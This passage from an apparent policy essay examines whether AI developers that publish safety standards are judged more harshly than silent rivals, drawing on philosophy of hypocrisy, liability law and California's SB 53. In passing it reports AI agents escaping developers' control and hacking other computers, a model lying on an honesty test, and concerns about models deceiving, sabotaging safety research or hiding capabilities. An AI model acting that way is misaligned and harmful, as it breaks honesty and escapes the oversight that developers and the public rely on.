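People who worry about AI safety are somewhat like Adrian if they regard Anthropic as one of their own. On Tierney's view, xAI couldn't dismiss their criticism by pointing out that they are harsher on Anthropic. But Anthropic could fairly ask whether they would treat another developer this way.

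The comparison only goes so far, because Anthropic is a separate company and most of its critics have no say in what it does. Fritz and Miller discuss a closer case, in which a mother scolds only one of two equally guilty sons. They think this is unfair and that she loses her standing to blame, just as a hypocrite does. But they add that she needn't scold the neighbours' children for the same fault, because she has a special relationship with her own. So the critics need a reason to concentrate on Anthropic, and they have some. Anthropic recruited people who shared their worries and asked for their trust. It is probably also more likely to listen than a company that never shared those worries. These are good reasons to address Anthropic first and at greater length, but they don't justify thinking that a missing filter is worse at Anthropic than at xAI.

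How someone would judge xAI matters more than how often they criticise it. Fritz and Miller distinguish people with a biased disposition from those whose blame varies with their mood or what else is on their mind. A signatory who would judge xAI just as severely if the subject came up isn't biased.

Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *A Duty Not to Remain Silent* that keeping quiet can be hypocritical, and that people suitably involved in a matter may have a duty to blame when someone asks them to. This suggests testing the signatories by asking what they think of the other developers. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre pass easily, since the institute they lead gave xAI a failing grade.

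### Whether to make the accusation at all

O'Brien and Whelan think that even if hypocrisy in politics is bad, calling it out is worse. They mainly object that the accusation attacks the speaker's standing without addressing the issue, yet people treat it as decisive. When Rhodes scholars at Oxford campaigned to remove a statue of Cecil Rhodes, some opponents argued as if the campaigners' hypocrisy settled whether the statue should stay.

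They also complain that the word "hypocrite" covers liars, the weak-willed and people who have deceived themselves, so it doesn't show how bad the conduct was. Calling someone a hypocrite doesn't help opponents agree either, because people tend to find hypocrisy in those they already dislike. Thomas Hobbes said he couldn't stand the Presbyterians because they were hypocrites, but O'Brien and Whelan cite David Runciman's suggestion that his dislike may have led him to call them that.

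Some of their reasons are specific to politics. Politicians in a democracy have to compromise with people they disagree with, so their public positions won't always match their private convictions. Being open about the mismatch would remove much of the complaint, but it can mean giving up some privacy. A politician who campaigns for state schools might have a child at a private school for severely disabled pupils, and she shouldn't have to reveal the child's condition to defend herself. A woman who campaigns for abortion rights shouldn't have to say whether she has had one. O'Brien and Whelan think demands for disclosure fall especially heavily on women.

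The argument from privacy doesn't apply to companies. A developer has some legitimate secrets, such as how to get round its safeguards, but it can admit that a filter is missing without explaining how to exploit the gap. The argument from compromise is also weaker for companies. A developer has to satisfy investors and staff who want different things, but nobody forces it to advertise itself as the safe one.

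The objection that hypocrisy distracts from the issue applies to some of what companies say. If Anthropic argues that every developer should have to test for biological risk, critics who bring up its own broken commitments are mostly changing the subject. But when a developer professes safety, much of what it says is about itself. If it tells customers that it puts safety first, its conduct is the best evidence of whether this is true, so critics who point to a mismatch are addressing the issue.

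The word "hypocrite" is too broad here. It could mean that Anthropic dropped a commitment its staff had used to reassure critics, or that the company has been lying from the start. Stating the first charge directly gives people a claim they can check and the company can answer.

Yaure (2025), in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, argues that challenging someone's standing to blame starts a conversation that can bring the two sides closer to a shared understanding of the wrong. Suppose Anthropic calls on the industry to slow down, and a rival objects that Anthropic abandoned its own pause. Anthropic then has to say whether it thinks each developer should stop when its own safeguards fall short, or only when the others stop too. If it gives the second answer, the rival can't accuse it of breaking the rule it now proposes, but can ask what Anthropic is doing to get everyone to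 stop.

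## Why a developer with published standards is easier to convict

A company that publishes rules for itself gives its critics something to quote, so it may attract more blame than a rival that publishes none, even if the two behave equally badly.

xAI is a clear example, even though it is hardly known for caution. In August 2025 it published a safety framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 per cent. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the episode for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep to their policies. Without the framework, a critic would have had to argue that developers should limit how often their models lie, defend a particular limit, and show that xAI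 understood the danger. xAI had already conceded all of this in writing. It had also picked a test that produces a number, so anyone who saw the score could see the problem.

xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. Gallagher thinks the risk of losing control is arguably greater with such models, because they act for themselves. But this is an argument about the meaning of a written rule, which is much shorter than an argument about what a careful developer would do.

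Breaches of vaguer rules are harder to prove. Google's framework commits it to new safety evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had also run additional ones. To prove a breach, a critic would have to settle what counts as "meaningful" and find out what Google tested in private.

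### Equal conduct, unequal records

Suppose two developers each commit 20 comparable lapses in a year, such as skipping a test or leaving out a safeguard. The first has published standards that cover 15 of its lapses. Outsiders discover 60 per cent of those 15 and 10 per cent of the other five. The second has published no standards, and outsiders discover 10 per cent of its 20 lapses.

| Lapses | Real number | Share that comes to light | Proven number |
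|---|---|---|---|
| First developer, covered by its standards | 15 | 60% | 9 |
| First developer, not covered | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| First developer, total | 20 | 47.5% | 9.5 |
| Second developer, total | 20 | 10% | 2 |

On average, the developer with standards ends up with nearly five times as many proven lapses, although the two behaved equally badly.

Suppose a journalist knows only the proven lapses, and finds four for the developer with standards and two for the silent one. If the same rates hold, the developer with standards had about 8 real lapses (4 ÷ 0.475) and the silent one had 20 (2 ÷ 0.1). The developer with standards would look twice as bad to the journalist, even though it had fewer than half as many lapses.

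The conclusion depends on the rates, which are invented. With four proven lapses against two, the developer with published standards has lapsed less often only if publishing them more than doubles the chance that a lapse is discovered. That seems likely for a rule with a number in it, and much less likely for a rule about what happens inside the company. Small counts are also unreliable. If outsiders find each lapse independently, there is still about a 19 per cent chance that they will find two or more at a silent developer with only eight. The journalist should conclude that the proven counts are weak evidence of which developer is worse, rather than that the silent one is.

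The example also assumes that the lapses are comparable, but a strict standard can create lapses of its own. Anthropic broke its policy by finishing one set of tests three days late, whereas a developer with no deadline could have taken another month without breaking a policy. But having a standard may also make staff more careful, which would reduce the number of lapses.

### Scores for the White House commitments

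A more systematic way to compare companies is to check them all against the same promises. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments to test models before release, protect them from theft and report their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper for a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024.

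The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, most of them narrow, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, were enough to show that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

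| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. They averaged about 17 per cent, and 11 scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats.

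A zero means that the researchers found no public document proving that a company had kept its word, so it doesn't show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have a good reason not to publish details of their security. Apple signed a year after the first group, so it had less time to produce documents. Some of the points that companies did get are generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they don't make any. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

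The scores therefore measure how many of its promises a company has visibly kept. Suppose one company does 27 of the 30 things it promised but documents only 15, while another does 18 and documents them all. The first scores 50 per cent and the second 60. Silence lowers a company's score in this study, whereas it improved a company's record in the example of the 20 lapses. Neither method measures conduct directly, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other. OpenAI scored highest in the study and later became the first company publicly accused of breaking California's AI safety law.

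The study doesn't include companies that made no promises. xAI wasn't a signatory, so it has no score that anyone could cite against it.

### What the law does with a published standard

Some legal rules treat a published standard as evidence that a developer broke a duty it had anyway. Others impose a new duty on the developer because it published the standard, and only these give it something more to be guilty of. Deception law doesn't fit neatly into either group, because everyone has a duty not to mislead people, but a developer can break that duty only by communicating something.

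| Rule | Does it reach a developer that published nothing? | What publishing a standard adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Yes | Evidence of what the developer knew and could have done |
| Consumer deception | Sometimes, if its silence misleads | A statement that may prove false |
| Securities fraud | Not for silence alone | A statement that may mislead investors |
| Negligent undertaking | Only if it took on a protective task in some other way | Possibly a new duty to do the task with care |
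| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it is large, since it must publish | A new duty to follow what it published |

#### Negligence

The families of people killed because of a missing pathogen filter could sue either developer in the matched comparison. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A developer owes this duty to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not it mentioned safety.

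A published standard makes the case easier to prove, because a developer that wrote about the filter in its framework can hardly deny knowing what the filter was for. A developer that published nothing could argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, but van der Merwe and colleagues think that warnings from experts and other AI companies would count against that argument. Courts also treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, even if the company never adopted those standards.

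Carelessness across the industry isn't a complete defence either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. A developer with no published standards could lose for the same reason if it and all its rivals left out a cheap filter.

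In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a streetcar company's private rules could not fix the standard of care it owed to others. The court reasoned that if careful companies had to answer for every rule they adopted, they would find it in their interest to adopt none. Many courts today let a jury hear about such rules as evidence, but neither breaking such a rule nor following it settles whether the company was negligent. This seems right for AI too. If a developer sets itself a limit stricter than reasonable care requires, slightly exceeding that limit isn't in itself careless.

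#### Misleading consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

This makes it easier to establish liability than blame. In the earlier example, the company whose website said every model was tested could be liable from June, when the sentence became misleading, but it became a hypocrite only in August, when its executives found out.

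States have similar laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under its law against deceptive and unfair practices. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, reports that the state accuses the company of aggressively marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan killings. The Florida Attorney General also asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for reckless and wilful conduct. If Florida is right about the killings, a company that had never called its chatbot safe would be just as responsible for helping to plan them, but it could defend itself more easily against the marketing charge.

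But consumer law can also reach a company that stays silent about safety. A business can deceive people by leaving something out, for example by selling an unfit product that customers will naturally assume is fit to use. The FTC can also act against unfair practices that aren't deceptive, if they cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practices' benefits don't outweigh. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, xAI's parent company, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair practices as well as fraudulent ones. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with AI agents that escaped their developers' control and broke into other people's computers. The nonprofits are suing all five companies together,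 regardless of how much each has professed safety.

#### Misleading investors

An investor who bought Anthropic's shares because of its safety policy and lost money might sue for securities fraud. The main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, bans false statements of important facts and half-truths that mislead investors. The investor must show that the company acted knowingly or at least recklessly, and that the deception caused the loss. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule about misleading statements, though a half-truth can.

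A stricter rule applies to the documents a company files when it first sells shares to the public. The company can be liable for a false statement of an important fact in them, even if it was an honest mistake. So an investor with a complaint about Anthropic's flotation would do best to find a false statement in the filing itself.

The statement must also be specific enough to be false. Courts call vague boasts "puffery" and assume that no reasonable investor relies on them. Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, publicly championed the company's ethics code and resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had broken it. Investors sued for fraud, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them because it regarded the code as aspirational.

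A precise claim carries more legal risk for a company than a vague one. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, discuss a suit over Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. Executives had called Cruise's cars "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". In 2025 the court dismissed the part of the case about "fully driverless", because investors would take it to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. But it let the part about Level 4 proceed, because an industry standard gives that term a technical definition that the court could measure the claim against.

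The Cruise case also shows how compulsory reports can help an accuser. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to give regulators a full account. The court compared the two accounts and found that they differed enough for investors to proceed with claims that the company had knowingly said something false.

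A court would probably treat "safety comes first" as puffery, but not "we will not release a model without this filter". The law is therefore most lenient towards the kind of statement that did most to build the reputation Anthropic's critics object to. Pao and colleagues, who are partners at a law firm, advise companies to watch for words such as "all" and "every" and to prefer plain, non-technical language in public. This is sensible legal advice, but a company that follows it may tell the public less.

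#### Promising to protect people

The doctrine of negligent undertaking can create a duty that a silent developer would not have. Its usual statement is in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. Section 323 concerns someone who undertakes to provide a service that he should recognise as necessary to protect another person or their property. He is liable for physical harm that results from doing it carelessly if

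- his carelessness increased the risk of the harm, or
- the harm happened because the other person relied on him.

Section 324A extends this to third parties. If a factory hires a firm to inspect its machines and the firm does so carelessly, an injured worker can sue the firm if the carelessness made the injury more likely, if the firm had taken over the factory's duty to its workers, or if the injury happened because the factory or the worker relied on the inspection.

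In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a vessel ran aground because the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse had gone out. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard need not have provided a lighthouse there, but once it did and sailors came to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep it working.

Suppose a developer announces that it will watch for customers who seem to be planning a biological attack and will alert the health authorities. It may have had no prior duty to alert them. If hospitals near one of these customers stop paying for their own monitoring because of the announcement, and the developer then ignores its system's warnings, it may be liable for deaths that a developer that had announced nothing would not be liable for. Breaking the promise is a further wrong because the hospitals gave up their own protection in reliance on it.

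A published safety framework will often fall short of this. It describes how a company means to run its business, and a court may doubt that this is a service to anyone in particular. Section 323 leaves open whether a promise counts if the person never begins to carry it out. The developer already has a duty to take reasonable care with its own models, so the doctrine matters most where the developer promises more than that.

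A suit filed in July 2026 seeks to apply the doctrine to an individual. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a man who survived a suicide attempt alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. He also claims that Altman personally took charge of the safety work on GPT-4o, the model Lines used, and ordered staff to finish it within days to launch before a rival. Lines argues that this made Altman liable for duties OpenAI already owed its customers, because Altman increased the risk and had taken over the company's duty. These correspond to two of the grounds in section 324A. The claim depends on what Altman did rather than what he said in public, so he could face it even if OpenAI had never professed safety.

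### California's SB 53 and GPT-5.3-Codex

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, turned the voluntary practice of publishing frameworks into a legal duty when it took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage in one incident. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

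The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about whether a company complies with its framework, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, points out that the companies choose the rules and the law only makes them follow them.

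The first public accusation came within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it, describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a safety framework that sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI didn't have definitive evidence that it was capable enough to be High, but couldn't rule it out and chose to be cautious.

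As Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), the Midas Project argued that because of the High rating, OpenAI also had to have safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The group said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

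OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its internal safety advisers that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It had explained its reading of the framework in the safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

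Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, who later drew up the complaints against Anthropic, thought the text was unambiguous. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

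That last point is persuasive. OpenAI wrote the rule, could have amended it at any time by publishing the change and its reasons, and had the most to gain from a lenient reading. Courts often resolve a real ambiguity in a contract against the party that drafted it, for similar reasons, though that doesn't settle how a court would read SB 53. But the dispute shows how a careful company can make itself easier to accuse. OpenAI gave the model a High rating before it was sure the model deserved one. If it had waited for certainty, its critics would have had no rule to cite. The rating should count in OpenAI's favour when we judge how much it cared, even if it then broke its own framework.

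No public ruling has settled the matter. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put in place the safeguards disputed in February, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

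In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations, this time under a separate document. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that in May the company had published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law. The framework committed OpenAI to giving each new model a tier from one to three for hacking, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It had assessed all three under the older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and described the new document as an explanation of how its existing practices met legal requirements. If this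 is a breach, a reader can easily see it by checking the safety reports against the framework and noticing that the tiers are missing.

California served OpenAI a subpoena in September and sued it over the hacking in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

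The first page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Only the accusation that OpenAI misled people depends on its assurances. The accusation that it endangered them would apply equally to a developer that had tested the same models in the same way and made no assurances.

### When a developer may not keep quiet

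SB 53 largely removes the option of publishing nothing, which made the silent developer hard to catch. In the example of the 20 lapses, the second developer had only two proven lapses because it published no standards. If the law made it publish standards covering 15 of its lapses, and outsiders found them at the same rate, its proven total would also rise to 9.5. The two developers' records would then be much better evidence of how they had behaved.

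But a developer that must publish a framework can still choose how much to commit to. Suppose its framework covers only five of its 20 lapses. Outsiders find three of those and, on average, 1.5 of the other 15. That makes 4.5 proven lapses, less than half the total for the developer with the fuller framework.

Companies have already responded in roughly this way. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic can therefore fall short of its detailed voluntary policy without breaking its legal duty to follow the framework, though a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could still break the law. It is hard to blame a company for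 wanting legal duties it can be sure of meeting, but this makes its most informative commitments the least enforceable.

Something similar happened with privacy. In the 1990s the FTC could accuse a website of breaking its privacy policy, but no general US law required it to have one. A California law that took effect in 2004 required commercial websites to post a policy and follow it. Companies responded by writing long policies that reserve broad rights and promise little.

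Compulsory publication also makes a framework weaker evidence that its developer cares about safety. Anthropic's choice to publish its policy in 2023 was some evidence that it cared. A developer that publishes the minimum because it would otherwise face a fine has shown only that it obeys the law. It has also made less of a promise, since it did not volunteer the assurance. Commitments beyond the minimum are then better evidence of how much a developer cares.

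Some developers can still stay silent about their safety standards, because SB 53 doesn't require those with less revenue to publish a framework. The law is also weak on what happens before release. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that it did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers the omission a mistake. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes one executive who thinks that such rules may be necessary and would also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

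Newer state laws will create records that don't depend on what a company chooses to tell the public. From January 2027, New York will require confidential summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut has passed a law requiring large developers to give their directors quarterly summaries of anonymous staff concerns about catastrophic risks. Pao and colleagues warn that investors could use these summaries to show what a company knew. If they are right, an indifferent developer that has never spoken publicly about the danger will find it harder to plead ignorance.

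Gallagher would go further and take the writing of standards away from the companies. Her model is financial accounting, where an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules. She also cites an opposing view from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who considers SB 53's open-endedness arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for officials to know which standards are best. He may be right about the more technical safeguards. But a few basic requirements, such as publishing the results of tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, would be fairly easy to specify and would apply equally to all companies, whether or not they profess safety.

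## Whether hypocrisy is better than open indifference for everyone else

Laws like California's SB 53 require the largest AI developers to publish safety standards, even if they would rather not have any. Some will probably claim to do more for safety than they do. A developer that lies about safety may deserve more blame than an openly indifferent rival and still do the public less harm, for example because people can hold it to what it claimed.

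### Vice's tribute to virtue

The seventeenth-century French moralist La Rochefoucauld called hypocrisy the tribute that vice pays to virtue. A man who hides his affairs, for example, admits by hiding them that he ought to be faithful. Thomas Hobbes called hypocrisy a "double iniquity", because the hypocrite does wrong and then adds a pretence. O'Brien and Whelan discuss both remarks and have more sympathy with the first. They think it is better to say the right thing and do the wrong one than to get both wrong. Hobbes's point that the hypocrite commits two wrongs is compatible with La Rochefoucauld's point that the standard survives them.

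O'Brien and Whelan give the example of human rights. Many democracies fall short of what they demand of other countries. It would be best if they behaved better, but it would be worse than the present situation if they avoided the charge of hypocrisy by never mentioning human rights again. Similarly, if every developer that had missed a safety target deleted it, there would be less hypocrisy, but no model would be safer. O'Brien and Whelan cite the philosopher Daniela Dover, who observes that people who tell others to practise what they preach are often more interested in stopping the preaching.

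Hannah Arendt, in *On revolution* (1963), took a much darker view of the hypocrite. She asks why hypocrisy should seem the worst vice when it involves hiding other vices out of shame. She draws on Socrates, who thought that a person capable of thought carries a witness inside himself, so that someone who commits a crime unseen still has to live with this witness. An ordinary liar keeps the witness because he knows what he is hiding. The hypocrite, in Arendt's sense, wants to convince himself as well as his audience, and plays the part so consistently that no witness is left to contradict him. She concludes that only the hypocrite is "really rotten to the core", because she thinks integrity can survive beneath every other vice.

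Her judgement is about self-deceivers rather than liars, and it applies fairly well to companies. A developer's closest equivalent to an inner witness is an employee who can tell the executives that their claims are untrue. A cynical developer may employ such people and ignore them, but one that believes its own claims may have nobody left who sees the problem, which makes the problem harder to correct. In this respect the public might be safer with an openly indifferent developer, whose staff at least know that there is no filter.

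But Arendt also argues in this chapter that the war on hypocrisy turned Robespierre's dictatorship into the Reign of Terror. The revolutionaries had reason to be angry, since Louis XVI had broken one oath after another. But motives are hidden, so the search for hypocrites had no natural end, and the revolutionaries went on to accuse each other. Critics who want to know whether Anthropic's executives truly care about safety have a much milder version of this problem, because no list of sacrifices could settle the question. An inspector can, however, establish whether a model has a filter.

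### Shklar's ranking

In *Putting Cruelty First*, the political theorist Judith Shklar (1982) instead ranks cruelty as the worst thing people do, with no higher value that could excuse it. She defines it as deliberately inflicting physical pain on a weaker being to cause anguish and fear. As O'Brien and Whelan report, she argues in *Ordinary Vices* (1984) that if hypocrisy were the worst vice, people could justify anything, including cruelty, as a way of avoiding it. A ruler who tortures prisoners openly could then claim to be better than one who does it in secret and praises the rule of law. Yet the ruler who hides the torture has reason to fear exposure by a journalist, which may not worry the other.

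In her essay, Shklar writes that hypocrisy and self-deception make cruelty easier, and so must also rank high among the vices. One of her examples, taken from Montesquieu, is the Spanish conquest of the Americas. The conquerors professed a religion that condemned what they were doing to the inhabitants. To go on thinking of themselves as Christians, they had to deny that the inhabitants were human. Their professed faith did not restrain them, and even gave them a motive to invent an excuse.

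A developer that leaves out a filter isn't cruel in Shklar's sense, because it doesn't want anyone to suffer. But her ranking extends naturally to carelessness with other people's lives, since the deaths matter more than the pretence. On this view, we should ask whether a developer's claims to care about safety make the harm easier or harder to cause. They make it easier if they make a regulator less vigilant or engineers feel so virtuous that they stop worrying, but harder if somebody inside the company can use them to stop a release.

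According to Times Higher Education, Shklar opposed trying to abolish hypocrisy in a liberal democracy partly because it allows people to wear masks and play roles. This is a reason to tolerate hypocrisy in people, who need some distance between their public and private lives, but it is a weak defense for a company whose customers want to know whether it tested its product.

She also had an explanation for why accusations of hypocrisy are so common. In passages from the book quoted in political scientist Brendan Nyhan's *Judith Shklar on hypocrisy* (2005), she describes two sides that share no moral commitments and so can't shake each other's convictions. Supporters and opponents of a war, for example, soon stop arguing about the war. The opponents accuse the supporters of using military necessity as a cover for political and economic gain, and the supporters call the opponents moral show-offs.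 Each side can accuse the other of failing to live up to its own standards, because contempt for hypocrisy is the only thing they still share.

This fits the statement against Anthropic rather well. Guillaume Verdon and the signatories who fear superintelligence could hardly have agreed on how quickly anyone should build it, but they could agree that Anthropic isn't what it says it is. On Shklar's account, a charge of this kind shows that a company has failed by its own standards, but not that it has broken an obligation everyone recognises. The signatories who worry about catastrophe share many of Anthropic's stated standards, so they can argue that it has done both.

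### How professing safety can change conduct

In their 2013 paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argue that a gap between a company's words and its actions is not necessarily bad. They treat communication as performative, meaning that talk helps bring things about as well as describing them, so ambitious talk can lead to improvements even if the company never fully lives up to it.

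Suppose a developer announces that outside experts will test every model, but hasn't arranged for anyone to do it. The head of safety has twice asked for money for this testing and been refused by the finance director. She can now ask again and point out that a journalist is bound to want the experts' names, an argument she couldn't make at a developer that was openly indifferent to safety.

She would be relying more on fear of embarrassment than on anyone's conscience. La Rochefoucauld says, in a maxim that Arendt quotes, that people make promises to the extent that they hope and keep them to the extent that they fear. Wildeford takes a similar view of AI companies in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Companies know that breaking a voluntary commitment could lead to public outrage and government action, and Wildeford thinks they take this risk to their reputations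 seriously.

This fear restrains a company only if people are paying attention. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which announced in 2018, after employee protests, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2021 it took on a $1.2 billion contract with Israel that suggested it was moving back towards national security work, and in 2025 it officially removed the commitment. Wildeford concludes that a company can drop a commitment whenever it likes and may face no consequences if nobody holds it to account.

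A public commitment can also put pressure on a developer to play down a danger, as Holden Karnofsky recalled happening under Anthropic's old policy. That pressure does less damage if outsiders can see whether the developer ran its tests.

One company's professed concern for safety can also affect what other companies do. Wildeford describes a path that starts with individual policies such as Anthropic's, leads to joint commitments to governments, and ends in industry practice and sometimes law. Airlines' voluntary standards similarly became the foundation of American federal rules. By the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had all published safety frameworks. Some of these companies may have meant very little by them, but once such documents were normal, California could require large developers to publish one and follow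 it. If the whole industry had been openly indifferent, legislators would have had no existing practice to build on.

Lisa Fairfax (2025), in *For Corporate Hypocrisy*, goes further than any of these writers. She is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and she argues that hypocrisy by companies is valuable in itself, apart from any value in their telling the truth. She lists four benefits:

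- A company's statement affirms and amplifies an emerging consensus about what matters.
- The accusation of hypocrisy shames the company into telling the truth.
- People who deal with the company can then make better-informed decisions.
- The company may change its behaviour to match what it said.

One of her examples is AT&T, which issued statements in support of voting rights. Critics then discovered that it was the largest corporate donor to the state legislators who had sponsored the restrictive voting laws it was condemning. This led to a shareholder proposal for the company to report on whether its political spending was consistent with its stated values. If AT&T had said nothing about voting, it could have made the same donations, and fewer people would probably have examined them.

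This is a good argument for ambitious statements combined with close scrutiny, but three of the four benefits arrive only after somebody has exposed the company. Until then, the hypocrite contributes to the consensus and deceives the people who rely on it. Exposure may also come too late. AT&T's critics could press it to change before the next election. Wildeford recalls that the 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. A large enough AI disaster might leave nobody alive to pass such a law. Patience is therefore much easier to justify when a developer falls short of its statements on reporting or staff training than when it claims a safeguard against mass death that it doesn't have.

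Aspirational talk also depends on employees, who can turn against it. Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter (2021), in *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, studied a cosmetics company known for its work on sustainability. The company's high aspirations raised its employees' moral expectations. Whether they called it hypocritical when its conduct didn't match its words depended on how they saw its motives and results. An employee who judges by results might forgive a missed target because the programme still does some good, while one who judges by principle might object even to a successful programme if she thinks the company runs it for publicity.

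A qualitative study of one company can't show how common these reactions are. But it helps explain why staff may accuse a committed company of hypocrisy but not an indifferent one, since nobody joined the indifferent company expecting better. It also suggests that aspirational talk has to produce some visible progress before the people who took it seriously give up. The head of safety needs colleagues who believe that the promise of outside testing is worth fighting for. If they decide it was only for show, some will stop trying and others will leave, and the next request for money will be easier to refuse.

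### Companies that hide what they do well

Companies can also avoid the charge of hypocrisy by saying less, which Fairfax calls "hushing". She thinks hushing is worse than hypocrisy and that harsh condemnation of hypocrisy encourages it. Research on companies' words and deeds has mostly been about those that claim too much, but Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, studied firms that earn a certification for their social or environmental practices and then don't publicise it. They explain this silence as a tactic for avoiding accusations of hypocrisy.

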